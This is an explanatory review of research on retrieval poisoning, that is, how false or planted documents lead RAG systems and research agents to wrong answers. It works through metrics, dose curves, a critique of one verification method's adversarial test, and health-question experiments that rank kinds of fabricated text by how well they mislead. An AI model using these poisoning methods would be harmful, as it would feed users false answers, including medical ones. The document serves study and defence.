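# How Planted and Misleading Evidence Degrades Evidence-Grounded AI Reasoning

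## Evidence grounding, corrupted evidence and how the damage is measured

To answer a question, a large language model can draw on its parametric knowledge, which it learned in training and stores in its numerical weights, and on text supplied with the question. Evidence grounding means making the model base its answer and reasoning on documents that a user supplies or a search system retrieves. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) lists ChatGPT, Claude, Google Search with AI Overviews and Microsoft's Bing chat among the products that retrieve text from the internet to inform their answers.

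Developers ground models in documents because training leaves gaps. A model's weights contain nothing from after its training data ends and cover some fields thinly, and a model that lacks a fact will often invent a plausible one. Documents can fix these problems, but the answers then depend on the documents. Researchers have tested that dependence by adding false or misleading documents to the evidence, and their results range from slight damage to near-total failure after a single document. The results vary partly because the systems differ, and partly because experiments define damage and count the amount of misleading evidence differently.

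### How a model answers from documents

The most common arrangement is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonedRAG*, describe it as three components: a database of texts, a retriever and a language model. The retriever converts the question Q and each text T into vectors, which are lists of numbers arranged so that texts on similar matters lie close together. It then scores every text by the similarity of the two vectors,

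S(Q, T) = Sim(f(Q), g(T)),

where f and g are the programs that produce the vectors and Sim is a standard measure of closeness. The system keeps the k texts with the highest scores, often five or ten, and puts them in the model's prompt with the question. Asked who runs OpenAI, such a system finds a Wikipedia sentence about Sam Altman, and the model answers "Sam Altman".

Neither step tests whether the text is true. The score measures how well text matches the question, and a false sentence about OpenAI's chief executive matches that question about as well as a true one.

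Standard RAG follows a fixed workflow, while a research agent is a model that chooses its own searches over many steps before it answers or writes a report. *Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of these systems, describes a cycle in which the agent breaks the question into smaller ones, searches and filters, keeps notes on what it has found, and writes up the result with citations. The agent can use the results of one search to choose the next. A false passage in a RAG prompt can spoil one answer, but in an agent's search results it can also change what the agent looks for next and how soon it stops looking.

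### What parametric knowledge adds

Studies differ on whether a model that already knows the right answer will resist a false document. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, points to studies in which models often ignore the supplied text when it conflicts with their training. In *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), by contrast, models usually failed after reading a wrong document, even on questions they answer correctly by themselves. When allowed to use its own knowledge, a Qwen model stayed right in only 8.2 percent of these cases and a Llama model in 12.0 percent.

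Jeripity Venkata (2026) argues in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* that these experiments studied different situations. Their results disagree partly because they created the false text in different ways. One older experiment changed only a name in a passage, so the surrounding details still pointed to the original person, and models kept their trained answer about 47 percent of the time. Another used fluent passages written to support the false answer, and models changed their answer about 96 percent of the time.

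Jeripity Venkata then tested five recent models on 450 factual questions, putting one confident false sentence before each question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence 99.1 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6 percent. When the models gave their own answer before seeing the contradiction, the rates fell to 85.1 percent for Claude and 84.0 percent for GPT-5.5. In that second setting, models accepted the contradiction less often for well-known facts than for obscure ones. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, accepted it on 84.6 percent of the least-known items and 53.8 percent of the best-known. The wording of the task mattered most. Instructing a model to answer from its own knowledge cut the rate at which it followed the false sentence from near 100 percent to between 6 and 71 percent, depending on the model.

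These rates are high, but the test was hard. The model saw a single false sentence with no true document beside it, and many of the questions were so obscure that trusting the document was reasonable. The figures still show why an experimenter needs to know what a model can answer without documents. Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, began with that check. Of 100 questions about common misconceptions, GPT-4o answered 74 correctly from memory and the much smaller LLaMA-3.1-8B answered 49. If GPT-4o gets one of those 74 questions wrong when it is given documents, ignorance can't explain the error.

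### Four kinds of bad evidence

Irrelevant text is the mildest kind of corrupted evidence. *NOVA* (2026), a paper on how confident models sound when they use retrieved passages, distinguishes passages on another topic from passages that are on topic but lack the information needed to answer the question. Neither type supports a wrong answer, but irrelevant text can still do harm. Jeripity Venkata cites an experiment on six models in which the presence of a passage, related or not, led models to disregard the answer they had learned in training in over 60 percent of cases.

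A document can support a wrong answer through honest error, without anyone intending to deceive. The most common case is text that was once true but is now outdated. *HoH* (2025), a benchmark of outdated information, found that accuracy dropped substantially when old passages were retrieved alongside current ones. Models that retrieved only outdated passages did worse than models that retrieved nothing useful. They gave confident wrong answers, whereas models with nothing useful tended to express uncertainty.

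A planted false claim is a document that someone wrote or altered to produce a particular wrong answer. In the running example of Zou and colleagues, the attacker adds a text that names Tim Cook as OpenAI's chief executive. The attacker could do this by editing a Wikipedia page, publishing fake news, or, as an insider, adding a file to a company's private database. It can be hard to tell from the text alone whether a false claim is planted or a mistake. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence in the Health Domain* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) uses both web pages that human assessors had marked as contrary to the medical consensus, whose writers may well have believed them, and documents that a language model generated to mislead.

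Putting instructions in a document is a separate problem, which security researchers call prompt injection. The attack works if the model follows the embedded command, for instance to output a certain name whenever a certain question comes up. A filter can look for commands, but a false claim looks like any other factual sentence, so it has to be checked against other evidence. The experiments below concern false claims, not instructions.

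Corrupted evidence covers both honest errors and planted claims, since a model that reads a wrong date faces the same difficulty whether the date is a mistake or was planted. Authentic evidence is the set of documents that support the correct answer. Documents can disagree without any of them being corrupted. Wang and colleagues give the example of Michael Jordan's year of birth, where 1963 is right for the basketball player, 1956 is right for the professor of the same name, and only the document that gives 1998 is wrong.

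### The paired test

To measure the damage, an experimenter asks a system the same questions under two conditions. In the clean condition, the system has authentic evidence. In the corrupted condition, the experimenter adds one or more corrupted documents and keeps the model, instructions and search tool the same. *DRNOISE* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, follows this pattern closely. Its clean collection contains background documents and the true records for a task. Its corrupted collection adds one false document, so any systematic difference between the two scores must come from that document.

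The design matters because retrieval can lower accuracy even when no document is false. When Yigit-Sert gave GPT-4o three Wikipedia passages for each question, it missed 28 of the 74 questions it had answered correctly from memory. The passages came from an automatic search, and Yigit-Sert suggests that some were incomplete or slightly off topic. GPT-4o missed 31 of the 74 when one of the three passages was false, 34 when two were, and 42 when all three were. Someone who saw only the last figure would attribute all 42 misses to false passages, although GPT-4o missed 28 without any.

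The same study also shows what happens when false evidence replaces authentic evidence. The prompt always held three passages, so each false passage replaced a true one. When all three were false, both the false passages and the lack of true ones contributed to the model's failures. An experiment that adds false documents to the collection without removing true ones can only partly separate these two causes, because a retriever that passes on its five best matches may still leave a true passage out of the prompt in favor of a false one.

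A control with no documents, which Amirshahi and colleagues include, shows what the model would have said from memory. A control without the planted documents shows whether the system reaches the false conclusion anyway. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tested six combinations of agent software and model this way, and none reached the false conclusion. If the conclusion appears in a later run that includes the planted documents, they are the likely cause.

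### Accuracy, faithfulness and adoption

Accuracy is the share of answers that are factually correct. Faithfulness is the degree to which the supplied evidence supports a response's claims, whether or not that evidence is true. The Supported Faithfulness Score is a faithfulness measure. Adoption rate is the share of answers or reports that assert the planted false claim.

An invented example shows how far these can diverge. A model is asked what year the Aldmere observatory opened. The correct answer is 1931, which appeared in the model's training data, but the search returns only a planted passage that says it opened in 1947.

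| Answer | Correct? | Faithful to the passage? | Adopts the planted claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947, from the passage | No | Yes | Yes |
| 1931, from memory | Yes | No | No |
| 1938, from neither | No | No | No |

A developer who checks only whether each claim has a source will pass the first answer, which is fully faithful but wrong, and reject the second, which is right but unfaithful. If the search had also returned an authentic passage, both 1947 and 1931 would have support in the evidence, and the developer could not tell which was right by checking for support alone.

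Which behaviour is better depends on the request. A lawyer who asks what a contract provides wants its actual terms, even if they contain a mistake. *When Context Misleads* (Jin, Yang and Chen, 2026) accounts for this by testing a model on the same question and text under two instructions. In "strict" mode, the model is asked to answer according to the text. In "truth" mode, it is warned that the text may mislead and asked for the factually correct answer. The paper's method for choosing between text and memory sets initial trust in the text at 0.9 in strict mode and 0.3 in truth mode, then adjusts it according to the model's confidence in each source. In tests with false text, the method recovered up to 65.4 percentage points more correct answers than plain RAG. In those cases the model could produce the right answer, but the false text had kept it out of the response.

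Researchers also use "faithful" to mean that a model accurately describes its own reasoning. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, asked Llama-3.1-70B to name the document whose removal would change its answer most, then removed each document in turn to check. The model named the right document on 26 percent of questions. A response can therefore cite a true record even when a false document influenced the answer most. In the experiments below, faithfulness means support from the evidence.

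Adoption rate goes by several names. Zou and colleagues report an "attack success rate", the share of targeted questions that receive the attacker's chosen answer. *DRNOISE* uses "conditional deference", which counts only the tasks that the system had solved in the clean condition:

conditional deference = (tasks solved clean that now receive the planted answer) ÷ (tasks solved clean).

Neither the adoption rate nor conditional deference equals the fall in accuracy. Suppose a system answers 80 of 100 questions correctly with clean evidence. After planting, 50 of those 80 answers switch to the planted answer and 6 become wrong in some other way. Of the 20 questions it had missed, the system now gives the planted answer to 10 and the correct answer to 4. Accuracy falls from 80 to 28 percent, a loss of 52 points. The adoption rate over all questions is 60 percent, and conditional deference is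 50 out of 80, or 62.5 percent. The adoption rate is less informative on yes-or-no questions, because every wrong answer is also the planted one.

None of the three captures how sure the model sounds. Yigit-Sert graded the wording of each wrong answer by hand, from 0 for hedged to 2 for assertive. GPT-4o's wrong answers averaged 1.6 points higher with three false passages than with clean ones. The evidence is weak because one person graded a small sample, but the gap covers most of the scale.

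### Dose

The dose is the amount of corrupted evidence present, given either as a count or as a share of what the model reads. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* uses a count, from zero to five documents, while Yigit-Sert uses a share, with 0, 33, 67 or 100 percent of three passages corrupted. One false passage is a third of the evidence in a prompt with three passages but a tenth in a prompt with ten, so results at "one document" and "33 percent" may not describe the same situation. The share will predict a model's behaviour better if the model tends to follow the majority of its passages, and the count will predict it better if one clear statement of an answer is enough to determine the model's answer.

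The share of planted documents in what a research agent reads is hard to fix in advance, because the agent decides how much to read and may never open a planted document. The number of documents planted in a collection can therefore differ from the number that reach the model, and a low adoption rate for a given number planted may only mean that the search did not find them.

### How to read a degradation curve

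A degradation curve plots a score against the dose of corrupted evidence. Yigit-Sert draws one from accuracy at the four shares and describes GPT-4o's decline as smooth and gradual. Such a curve does not necessarily mean that the model reasons a little worse with every false passage.

In a hypothetical test, a system answers 100 questions correctly with clean evidence. The first planted passage turns 30 of those answers wrong, the second another 20 and the third another 10. The other 40 stay correct throughout.

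| Planted passages | Questions that flip at this dose | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 100% |
| 1 | 30 | 70% |
| 2 | 20 | 50% |
| 3 | 10 | 40% |

The average falls from 100 to 70, 50 and then 40, but each affected question goes from right to wrong at a single passage. The dose at which a question's answer flips is its threshold, and the height of the curve at any dose is the share of questions with higher thresholds. The curve is smooth because the thresholds differ, and it flattens because the questions that are easiest to flip go first. After the third passage, this system has reached saturation, the point beyond which more corrupted evidence does little further damage. The remaining 40 questions don't flip at any dose.

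Psychologists ran into the same difficulty with learning. *Slow or sudden*, a paper on learning curves in neuroscience, explains that averaging across a group of animals hides how abruptly many of them go from novice to expert. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* recalls an early warning from the psychologist William Estes that an endless variety of individual curves could produce the same average. The averages in the table could likewise hide abrupt changes on individual questions, but they would look the same if every question had a 70 percent chance of a correct answer after one passage, 50 percent after two and 40 percent after three. To tell the two cases apart, an experimenter has to run each question several times at each dose, or at least publish the results question by question.

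An answer can also flip suddenly after the model's probability for it has changed gradually. Naphade records both the printed answer to a yes-or-no question and the probability the model assigns to "Yes". That probability can fall from 0.9 to 0.55 over several documents while the answer stays the same, and then the next document changes the answer.

The threshold of an average differs from the threshold of a single question and depends on a standard that somebody sets. If the system in the table must answer at least 60 percent of questions correctly, it breaks at two passages; if 45 percent is enough, it breaks at three. Pharmacologists make a similar distinction between the strength of an effect at a given dose and the share of a population that responds to that dose. The average in the table is like the second measure, with questions as the population and passages as the dose, and half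 the questions have responded at two passages.

Averages of individual thresholds also need care, because they leave out answers that never flip. Naphade gave four models up to ten web documents that opposed their initial answer on controversial yes-or-no questions, and counted how many it took to reverse that answer. The means were low, at 1.27 to 1.52 documents, but they cover only the 63 to 68 percent of questions that flipped. On the rest, ten documents were not enough or the supply ran out. In the invented example, the mean threshold by this method is 1.67 passages, which makes the system seem fragile even though it keeps 40 percent of its answers at any dose. Naphade also found that paraphrases of a single document flipped more questions than distinct documents did, but took more documents on average. Both results can hold because the two means cover different sets of questions, and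 the larger set probably includes more questions whose answers are hard to reverse.

All of these thresholds were observed in tests, so a different set of false passages might do more damage at the same dose. For some methods, researchers can instead prove a certified accuracy, which is the share of questions the method is guaranteed to answer correctly no matter what a stated number of corrupted passages contain.

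## Claim-by-claim verification with adversarial evidence: a 5.5 percent drop

*The Reasoning Trap* (Shin, 2026) describes Evidence-Grounded Socratic Reasoning (EGSR), a method that checks its reasoning against the documents before finalizing an answer. When the documents included adversarial evidence, EGSR's faithfulness score fell by 5.5 percent, one of the smallest losses in tests of corrupted evidence, and its accuracy stayed the same. How reassuring this is depends on how the score treats planted text and how much of that text the model read.

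EGSR was originally a remedy for a problem in multi-agent debate, where several copies of a model argue over a question for a few rounds and then agree on an answer. The study found that debate can make the reasoning less faithful to the evidence while leaving accuracy mostly intact. In one debate format, GPT-4o kept 88 percent of the accuracy it had when answering alone, but its faithfulness score dropped by 43 percent. Shin attributes this to the debaters receiving the documents only once, at the start, and then working from each other's arguments. EGSR has the model return to the documents in every round. The adversarial-evidence test, one of the study's 16 conditions, checked the robustness of this remedy.

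### How EGSR checks a claim

The test material is SciFact, a fact-checking dataset built from biomedical papers and introduced in *Fact or Fiction* (Wadden, Lin and colleagues, 2020). Its claims come from sentences in which one paper cites another. Annotators marked whether the cited paper's abstract supports the claim, refutes it or lacks the information to decide. A system has to find the relevant abstracts among 5,183. *Synthetic Disinformation Attacks on Automated Fact Verification Systems* (Du, Bosselut and Manning, 2022) gives the example of a claim that taxing sugary drinks had no effect on new cases of type 2 diabetes in India. The matching abstract counts against this claim because it projects that a 20 percent tax would cut new cases by 1.6 percent over a decade.

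EGSR divides the work among three roles. The Debater reads the claim and the evidence and drafts the reasoning. The Questioner looks for weak points in that reasoning and asks about them. For the tax claim, it might ask what studies found about diabetes rates after such a tax. The Checker looks for the answer in the evidence. EGSR then removes or qualifies any statement that the answer shows to be unsupported, and keeps the rest.

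Each round has one question, which is one of six fixed types, such as probing an assumption or looking for a counterexample. The system retrieves the five passages that best match the question and rates whether they are enough to answer it. The Checker then answers using only those passages, without seeing the original claim or the earlier reasoning. EGSR then updates its verdict.

Hiding the claim keeps it from influencing how the Checker reads the passages, but it doesn't protect against a false passage and may remove a safeguard. A Checker with access to the Debater's reasoning could detect that a retrieved passage contradicts it. Without that reasoning, the Checker can compare a passage reporting a rise in diabetes after the tax only with the other four passages and what GPT-4o learned in training.

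EGSR runs for at most three rounds. It stops early once it meets two of three conditions:

- the sufficiency rating is at least 0.75;
- the verdict is stable;
- the confidence gap, presumably between the leading verdict and the next, exceeds 0.20.

According to Shin, 90 percent of runs stop after one round. Most runs retrieve five passages once and check them once, so the method deserves little credit for reading the evidence repeatedly. None of the stopping conditions tests whether the evidence is true. A planted passage that answers the question directly and confidently could raise both the sufficiency rating and the confidence gap, ending the run before a second question retrieves anything that contradicts it.

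The paper also lists the algorithm as numbered steps, which differ from the description above. There, the Debater answers the questions, the Checker tests each answer against the evidence, and the run stops when every answer passes. Planted text would probably affect this version differently, because the Debater has access to the claim and its own earlier reasoning, which gives it more to compare a false passage with. The five-passage retrieval and the 90 percent figure belong to the description with the blind Checker, so the experiments probably used that version.

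### What the Supported Faithfulness Score counts

The study measures faithfulness with the Supported Faithfulness Score, or SFS. GPT-4o first splits a response into atomic claims, which are single statements that a reader could check one at a time. Each claim c then gets a score from its comparison with every passage e in the evidence set E:

s(c) = the largest value, over all passages e in E, of sim(c, e) × verified(c, e).

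The first factor, sim, measures how close the claim and the passage are in meaning. The second is 1 if a separate language model judges that the passage entails the claim (if the passage is true, the claim must be too), and 0 otherwise. A claim's score is therefore its similarity to the closest passage judged to entail it, or 0 if there is no such passage. The SFS of the response is the mean of its claims' scores.

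A response with four claims that score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0 has an SFS of 2.4 ÷ 4, or 0.60. Suppose a planted passage leads the model to replace the second claim with a falsehood, worded about as closely to the planted passage as the old claim was to its source. If E includes the planted passage, the falsehood scores about 0.8 and the SFS stays near 0.60. If E contains only authentic passages, the falsehood scores 0 and the SFS falls to 1.6 ÷ 4, or 0.40. If the Checker catches the falsehood and deletes it, the SFS is 1.6 ÷ 3, or 0.53.

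| What happens to the second claim | SFS if planted text counts as evidence | SFS if only authentic text counts |
|---|---|---|
| The true claim stays | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| A planted falsehood replaces it | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| EGSR deletes it | 0.53 | 0.53 |

In the middle column, the response that repeats the falsehood outscores the one that leaves it out.

The formula also uses only the best passage, so it ignores disagreement among passages. If four authentic passages contradict a claim and a planted one entails it, the claim gets full credit. Shin chose this rule so that a claim with one good source would not lose points for lacking a second, which is reasonable when all the sources are sound. When sources conflict, the rule can give the better answer a lower score. For example, a statement that studies disagree about the tax would probably earn zero, since no single passage entails it.

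Shin planned to check SFS against human ratings of faithfulness but abandoned the comparison because the raters did not agree with one another. Three people rated 200 SciFact responses on a five-point scale, and all gave the same rating to only 4.5 percent of them. Agreement was no higher than 0.018 in either this group or a group of ten raters working in Korean, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two people who took part in both groups also changed their average ratings between them, one down by 0.8 points and the other up by 1.4. Shin concludes that such ratings are too unstable to calibrate a metric against. The instructions may be partly to blame, because Wadden and colleagues' trained annotators reached 0.75 on a similar scale when they only had to label whether an abstract supported a claim. Without reliable human ratings, nobody knows whether a reader would notice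 the change in SFS that adversarial evidence caused.

### The result

Shin ran GPT-4o on 300 SciFact claims in each condition. Four of the conditions matter here.

| Condition | Accuracy | SFS | Model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.588 | 0.349 | 0.794 |
| Plain RAG | 0.481 | 0.301 | 0.753 |
| EGSR | 0.482 | 0.343 | 0.536 |
| EGSR with adversarial evidence | 0.483 | 0.324 | 0.522 |

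The paper describes the last row with two percentages that use different baselines. EGSR scored 5.5 percent lower with adversarial evidence than with clean evidence ((0.343 − 0.324) ÷ 0.343), and its adversarial score was 93 percent of the zero-shot score (0.324 ÷ 0.349). In the zero-shot condition, GPT-4o answered in a single pass, evidently with documents in its prompt, since it cited 62 percent of the supplied evidence. The 7 percent gap from zero-shot overstates the effect of the adversarial evidence, because EGSR already scored slightly below zero-shot with clean evidence.

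Zero-shot answering beat EGSR on both measures. Switching to EGSR lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by more than 10 points before anyone tampered with the evidence. Plain RAG lowered it by about as much, which fits Yigit-Sert's finding that retrieved passages can reduce accuracy even when none of them is false.

EGSR's steady accuracy is weak evidence of robustness, because its accuracy was already low. Of the 300 claims, annotators marked 124 as supported, 112 as lacking information and 64 as refuted. A program that always answered "supported" would be right on 41 percent of them, and EGSR was right on 48 percent. EGSR's accuracy with and without adversarial evidence differs by less than one claim in 300, but it may have got different claims right each time. Adversarial evidence could have made twenty correct answers wrong while twenty wrong answers happened to become correct. The paper reports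 only the totals, but its raw outputs are public, so the answers could be compared claim by claim.

The study also doesn't show that EGSR kept the loss small, because it tested no other method with adversarial evidence. A 5 percent loss for plain RAG would suggest that the planted text was weak, while a 40 percent loss would suggest that EGSR's questioning and checking helped.

### The pre-registered test

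Shin preregistered a prediction that EGSR would keep at least 90 percent of its clean score when given adversarial evidence. The clean score was 0.343, so the threshold was 0.309, and EGSR scored 0.324. If EGSR kept exactly 90 percent, a result at least this favorable would occur by chance about 18 times in 1,000 (p = 0.018). The paper counts the prediction as confirmed.

However, the prediction was one of eight, and testing more predictions makes it more likely that one succeeds by luck. The paper corrects for this with a threshold of 0.0100, which the prediction fails because its p-value is 0.018. An appendix reports that seven of the eight tests passed with p-values below 0.01, which contradicts the 0.018 in the paper's list of results.

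The stated threshold also doesn't match the stated method, the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which has no single threshold. As *Using Bayesian statistics in confirmatory clinical trials in the regulatory setting* explains, the procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its own limit. The limit is α/K for the smallest, where α is the overall error rate and K is the number of tests, then α/(K − 1) for the next, and so on. Once one test fails, all later tests fail too. With α at 0.05 and eight tests, the limits rise from 0.0063 to 0.05, and the paper's threshold of 0.0100 applies only to the fourth-smallest p-value.

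Five of the other predictions have p-values of 0.003 or less, and another has 0.43. For the remaining one, that a version of EGSR with a smaller model costs less to run, the paper reports a 47 percent saving but no p-value. If that missing p-value is below 0.0167, the adversarial-evidence prediction ranks seventh, where the limit is 0.025, and passes. Otherwise it fails. A saving that large suggests a small p-value, so the adversarial-evidence prediction probably passes, but the published numbers are not enough to confirm this.

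Even a pass would support only the modest conclusion that the loss is smaller than 10 percent. A rough calculation from the p-value, assuming normally distributed error, puts the loss between 1 and 10 percent. That range applies only to the adversarial evidence used in the experiment, which the paper barely describes.

### Why the loss might be small

Shin describes the robustness test as "adversarial evidence injected into E." The paper doesn't say how many passages were injected, what share of the evidence they made up, or who or what wrote them. It also omits whether they stated a specific false conclusion and how often they were among the five passages the Checker read. Shin leaves the exact prompts to supplementary files. The small loss has several possible explanations, with very different implications for anyone who might rely on the method.

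The most favorable explanation is that the Checker removed statements that rested on planted text. But it can recognize such a statement only if the retrieved passages fail to support it, and planted passages are meant to support it. Deleting claims can also raise or lower the SFS, because the score is a mean. Removing a claim that scores zero raises it, so a method can protect its score by making fewer claims. The paper therefore recommends reporting the number of claims alongside the score, but it gives no claim count for this condition.

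Authentic evidence may have stayed in place and outweighed the planted text. The word "injected" suggests that the experiment added passages without removing any. But many SciFact claims have little authentic evidence. For the 112 claims that annotators marked as lacking information, no cited abstract settles the claim, and a planted passage might be the only text that does. Most of the rest have only one relevant abstract. Of the 1,409 claims in the full dataset, 893 have at least one abstract that supports or refutes them, and 830 of those have exactly one. Two planted passages among the Checker's five would usually outnumber the authentic evidence.

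Planted text may also have counted as support in the scoring. The paper never states which passages it used to score this condition, but it uses the symbol E both for the set that received the adversarial evidence and for the set in the scoring formula. Taken literally, this notation means that planted passages counted as evidence, as in the middle column of the table above. The 5.5 percent loss would then tell us almost nothing about how often EGSR adopted the planted claims. The figure is more informative if the planted passages were excluded from scoring. In that case, if a supported claim typically earns 0.7, a fall of 0.019 means that about 3 in every 100 claims lost their support, after subtracting any that gained it.

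Finally, there may have been too little planted text to matter, or the retriever may not have selected it. Earlier results on the same 300 claims show how much damage a large amount can do. Du and colleagues used GROVER, a language model trained on news text, to write ten articles for each claim. They split the articles into paragraphs and added 21,963 of these to the 5,183 real abstracts, so that four in five documents were fabricated. The scores of three fact-checking systems of the time fell from 51.0, 58.0 and 55.5 to 25.6, 37.5 and 41.3, losses of 26 to 50 percent.

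Those losses are not directly comparable with EGSR's, because the older systems used much smaller language models and were scored more strictly. Under Wadden and colleagues' rule, a system earns credit only for finding an abstract that annotators had marked as evidence and labelling it correctly. A planted document can therefore never earn credit, and citing one lowers the score.

A small amount of planted evidence can also greatly reduce accuracy. Du and colleagues ran a larger experiment on FEVER, a dataset of claims to check against Wikipedia, using only claims that the evidence refutes or leaves undecided. In one version, they limited the fabricated evidence to one sentence per claim. That sentence cut one system's accuracy from 73.1 to 34.8 percent, and removing the limit lowered it only a little further, to 28.6 percent. A second system fell from 75.9 to 60.9 percent with one sentence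 and to 51.9 percent without the limit. With one sentence, the first system's accuracy fell more on undecided claims, from 72.1 to 22.4 percent, than on refuted claims, from 74.0 to 47.2 percent.

SciFact's 112 undecided claims should be similarly exposed. If the planted passages had often reached the Checker and misled it, EGSR's accuracy on those claims should have dropped. The unchanged total suggests that the passages seldom reached the Checker, that they didn't mislead GPT-4o, or that EGSR was already getting most of those claims wrong. The paper doesn't report results for each type of claim, which could help separate these possibilities.

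The kind of text matters as well as the amount. GROVER's articles lowered accuracy on FEVER by more than 40 points, but when Du and colleagues replaced them with a pool of 74 million online news documents, accuracy fell by only about 3. The news articles shared keywords with the claims, while GROVER had generated each article with the claim as its title. Without knowing which kind of text EGSR was tested on, a reader can't tell whether a drop of 5.5 percent is impressive.

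The same experiment included a control that Shin's lacks. When random sentences from the original collection replaced the fabricated ones, accuracy fell by about 7 percent instead of about 30 percent, so most of the damage came from what the fabricated sentences claimed. A change as small as 0.019 in SFS could come from having extra text in the prompt, whether or not that text was false.

### Re-reading the evidence and finding the truth

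Shin supports EGSR with a mathematical argument as well as an experiment. It uses mutual information, written I(E; O), which measures how much a person who sees the output O learns about the evidence E. In a debate where the models see the documents only at the start, each round works from the previous round's output. Information about the documents can get lost along the way, and later rounds have no means of recovering it:

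I(E; Oₜ₊₁) ≤ I(E; Oₜ).

This is the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. EGSR escapes it by consulting the documents again. If each round keeps the earlier output and adds a new item A drawn from the evidence, then

I(E; Oₜ₊₁) = I(E; Oₜ) + I(E; A | Oₜ) ≥ I(E; Oₜ).

The added term is the information A contains about the evidence beyond what the earlier output contained. It can't be negative, so the total never falls.

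The argument holds for any evidence E, even if E is full of falsehoods. If a planted passage gives one of two dates for an event, chosen by a coin toss, a response that copies the date carries one bit of information about the evidence and none about when the event took place. EGSR's guarantee therefore concerns faithfulness to the evidence, and a method can fully satisfy it while repeating everything an attacker wrote.

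The data processing inequality also limits what re-reading can achieve. If a model's training included nothing about a subject, its answer can draw only on the documents, so the answer cannot contain more information about the truth than they do, however many times the model rereads them. Only outside knowledge, such as facts learned in training or a judgment about which sources are trustworthy, can make up for what corrupted evidence leaves out.

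The theorem also does not match the method, because it assumes that every round keeps all earlier output, while EGSR deletes statements that fail the Checker's test. Deletion is the step most likely to help against planted text. A version that only added material would satisfy that assumption, but it would keep a false claim from the first round even after evidence against it appeared in the second.

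### How far the result extends

The adversarial-evidence result comes from one model, GPT-4o, tested with a single, unstated amount of adversarial evidence. Shin repeated five of the 16 conditions with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, including EGSR with clean evidence but not the adversarial condition. GPT-4o was already two years old when the paper appeared.

The study also ran all 16 conditions on a second dataset, 1,000 FEVER claims, but to save money it took EGSR's evidence from the model itself instead of a search. The paper describes this version as closer to self-questioning than to the original method. These results therefore can't show what happens when an outsider plants documents among the ones EGSR retrieves.

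Because only one dose was tested, the result also doesn't show how the score changes as the dose increases. After the 5.5 percent loss, the score could continue to fall gradually, or it could collapse at a slightly higher dose, when planted passages fill most of the Checker's five places. Shin writes that the threshold at which adversarial evidence breaks EGSR "remains an open empirical question." Finding it would require running the same claims at several known doses and scoring each response against the authentic passages alone.

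## Health questions with helpful and harmful documents: the mix and the kind of falsehood

Shin tested a single amount of false text and reported neither the amount nor the kind. Amirshahi and colleagues varied both. They asked language models 49 health questions and supplied documents of known quality. With one false document in the prompt, accuracy ranged from nearly zero to about what the models achieved with no document.

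### The questions and the documents

The questions come from two collections made for TREC, a series of evaluations for search systems. The 2020 collection is about COVID-19 ("Can pneumococcal vaccine prevent COVID-19?"), and its documents are news articles from the early months of the pandemic. The 2021 collection covers general health topics, such as zinc supplements in pregnancy and duct tape for warts, and its documents are ordinary web pages. Each question is about whether a treatment works and has a yes-or-no answer based on medical evidence.

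Human assessors had already judged the documents. A helpful document is credible, useful and in agreement with the medical consensus, while a harmful one contradicts the consensus. The study kept the 22 COVID questions and 27 general questions that had at least one document of each kind, with 422 helpful and 296 harmful documents in total.

It also used six types of machine-made adversarial document. Two types reword an existing harmful page. A third is a helpful page with its factual claims reversed. Two more are new texts that imitate harmful pages, either from other questions or from the same question. The last, which the study calls "Liar", is a new text that asserts the wrong answer and isn't based on an existing page.

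Each question came in three versions. The neutral version asked whether the treatment works, and the other two added an assumption by the user, which was right in one and wrong in the other. Gemini 2.0 Flash classified each response's position on the treatment, and the response counted as correct if that position matched the medical evidence. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, classified the same responses and mostly agreed with Gemini, with agreement scores of 0.90 on the COVID set and 0.82 on the general set, where 1 is perfect agreement.

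### One document at a time

In the main test, six models answered each question with a single document in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of correct responses to neutral questions for the two strongest models.

| Document in the prompt | GPT-4.1, general | GPT-5, general | GPT-4.1, COVID | GPT-5, COVID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 81.6 | 86.3 | 86.3 |
| Helpful | 98.2 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 94.8 |
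| Harmful | 37.7 | 43.4 | 70.3 | 80.2 |
| Harmful page, paraphrased | 62.9 | 57.7 | 83.4 | 85.5 |
| Harmful page, rewritten | 60.7 | 55.9 | 86.0 | 90.7 |
| Helpful page, facts reversed | 34.5 | 37.1 | 78.8 | 82.9 |
| Imitation, other questions | 20.5 | 25.3 | 59.6 | 73.6 |
| Imitation, same question | 6.1 | 6.5 | 39.9 | 59.1 |
| Liar | 4.4 | 2.6 | 19.2 | 31.1 |

All of the evidence is false in every row from "Harmful" down, yet GPT-4.1's accuracy on general health questions ranges from 62.9 to 4.4 percent. The damage therefore depends on the kind of falsehood, not only on its share of the evidence. GPT-4.1 could correctly answer 24 of the 27 general questions, but only about 10 of its 229 responses were correct when it was given a Liar text. The newer GPT-5 did no better on that set, and the other four models got between 0.4 and 2.2 percent right.

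Amirshahi and colleagues attribute the ranking of the types to how freely the writer could make the false case. A Liar text isn't tied to the wording of an existing page, so it can be more fluent, confident and complete, while a paraphrase keeps its source's weaknesses. This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't measure fluency or confidence. The explanation also doesn't account for why paraphrases did less damage than the original harmful pages. On general questions, GPT-4.1 scored 62.9 percent with paraphrases and 37.7 percent with the original pages.

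The restating model may have softened the claims. The averages also weight the questions differently, because the study has one adversarial text of each type for every helpful document. A question with ten helpful documents and two harmful ones counts ten times in the adversarial rows and twice in the harmful row. Comparing the harmful and adversarial documents within each question would show which explanation is right, and the responses are public.

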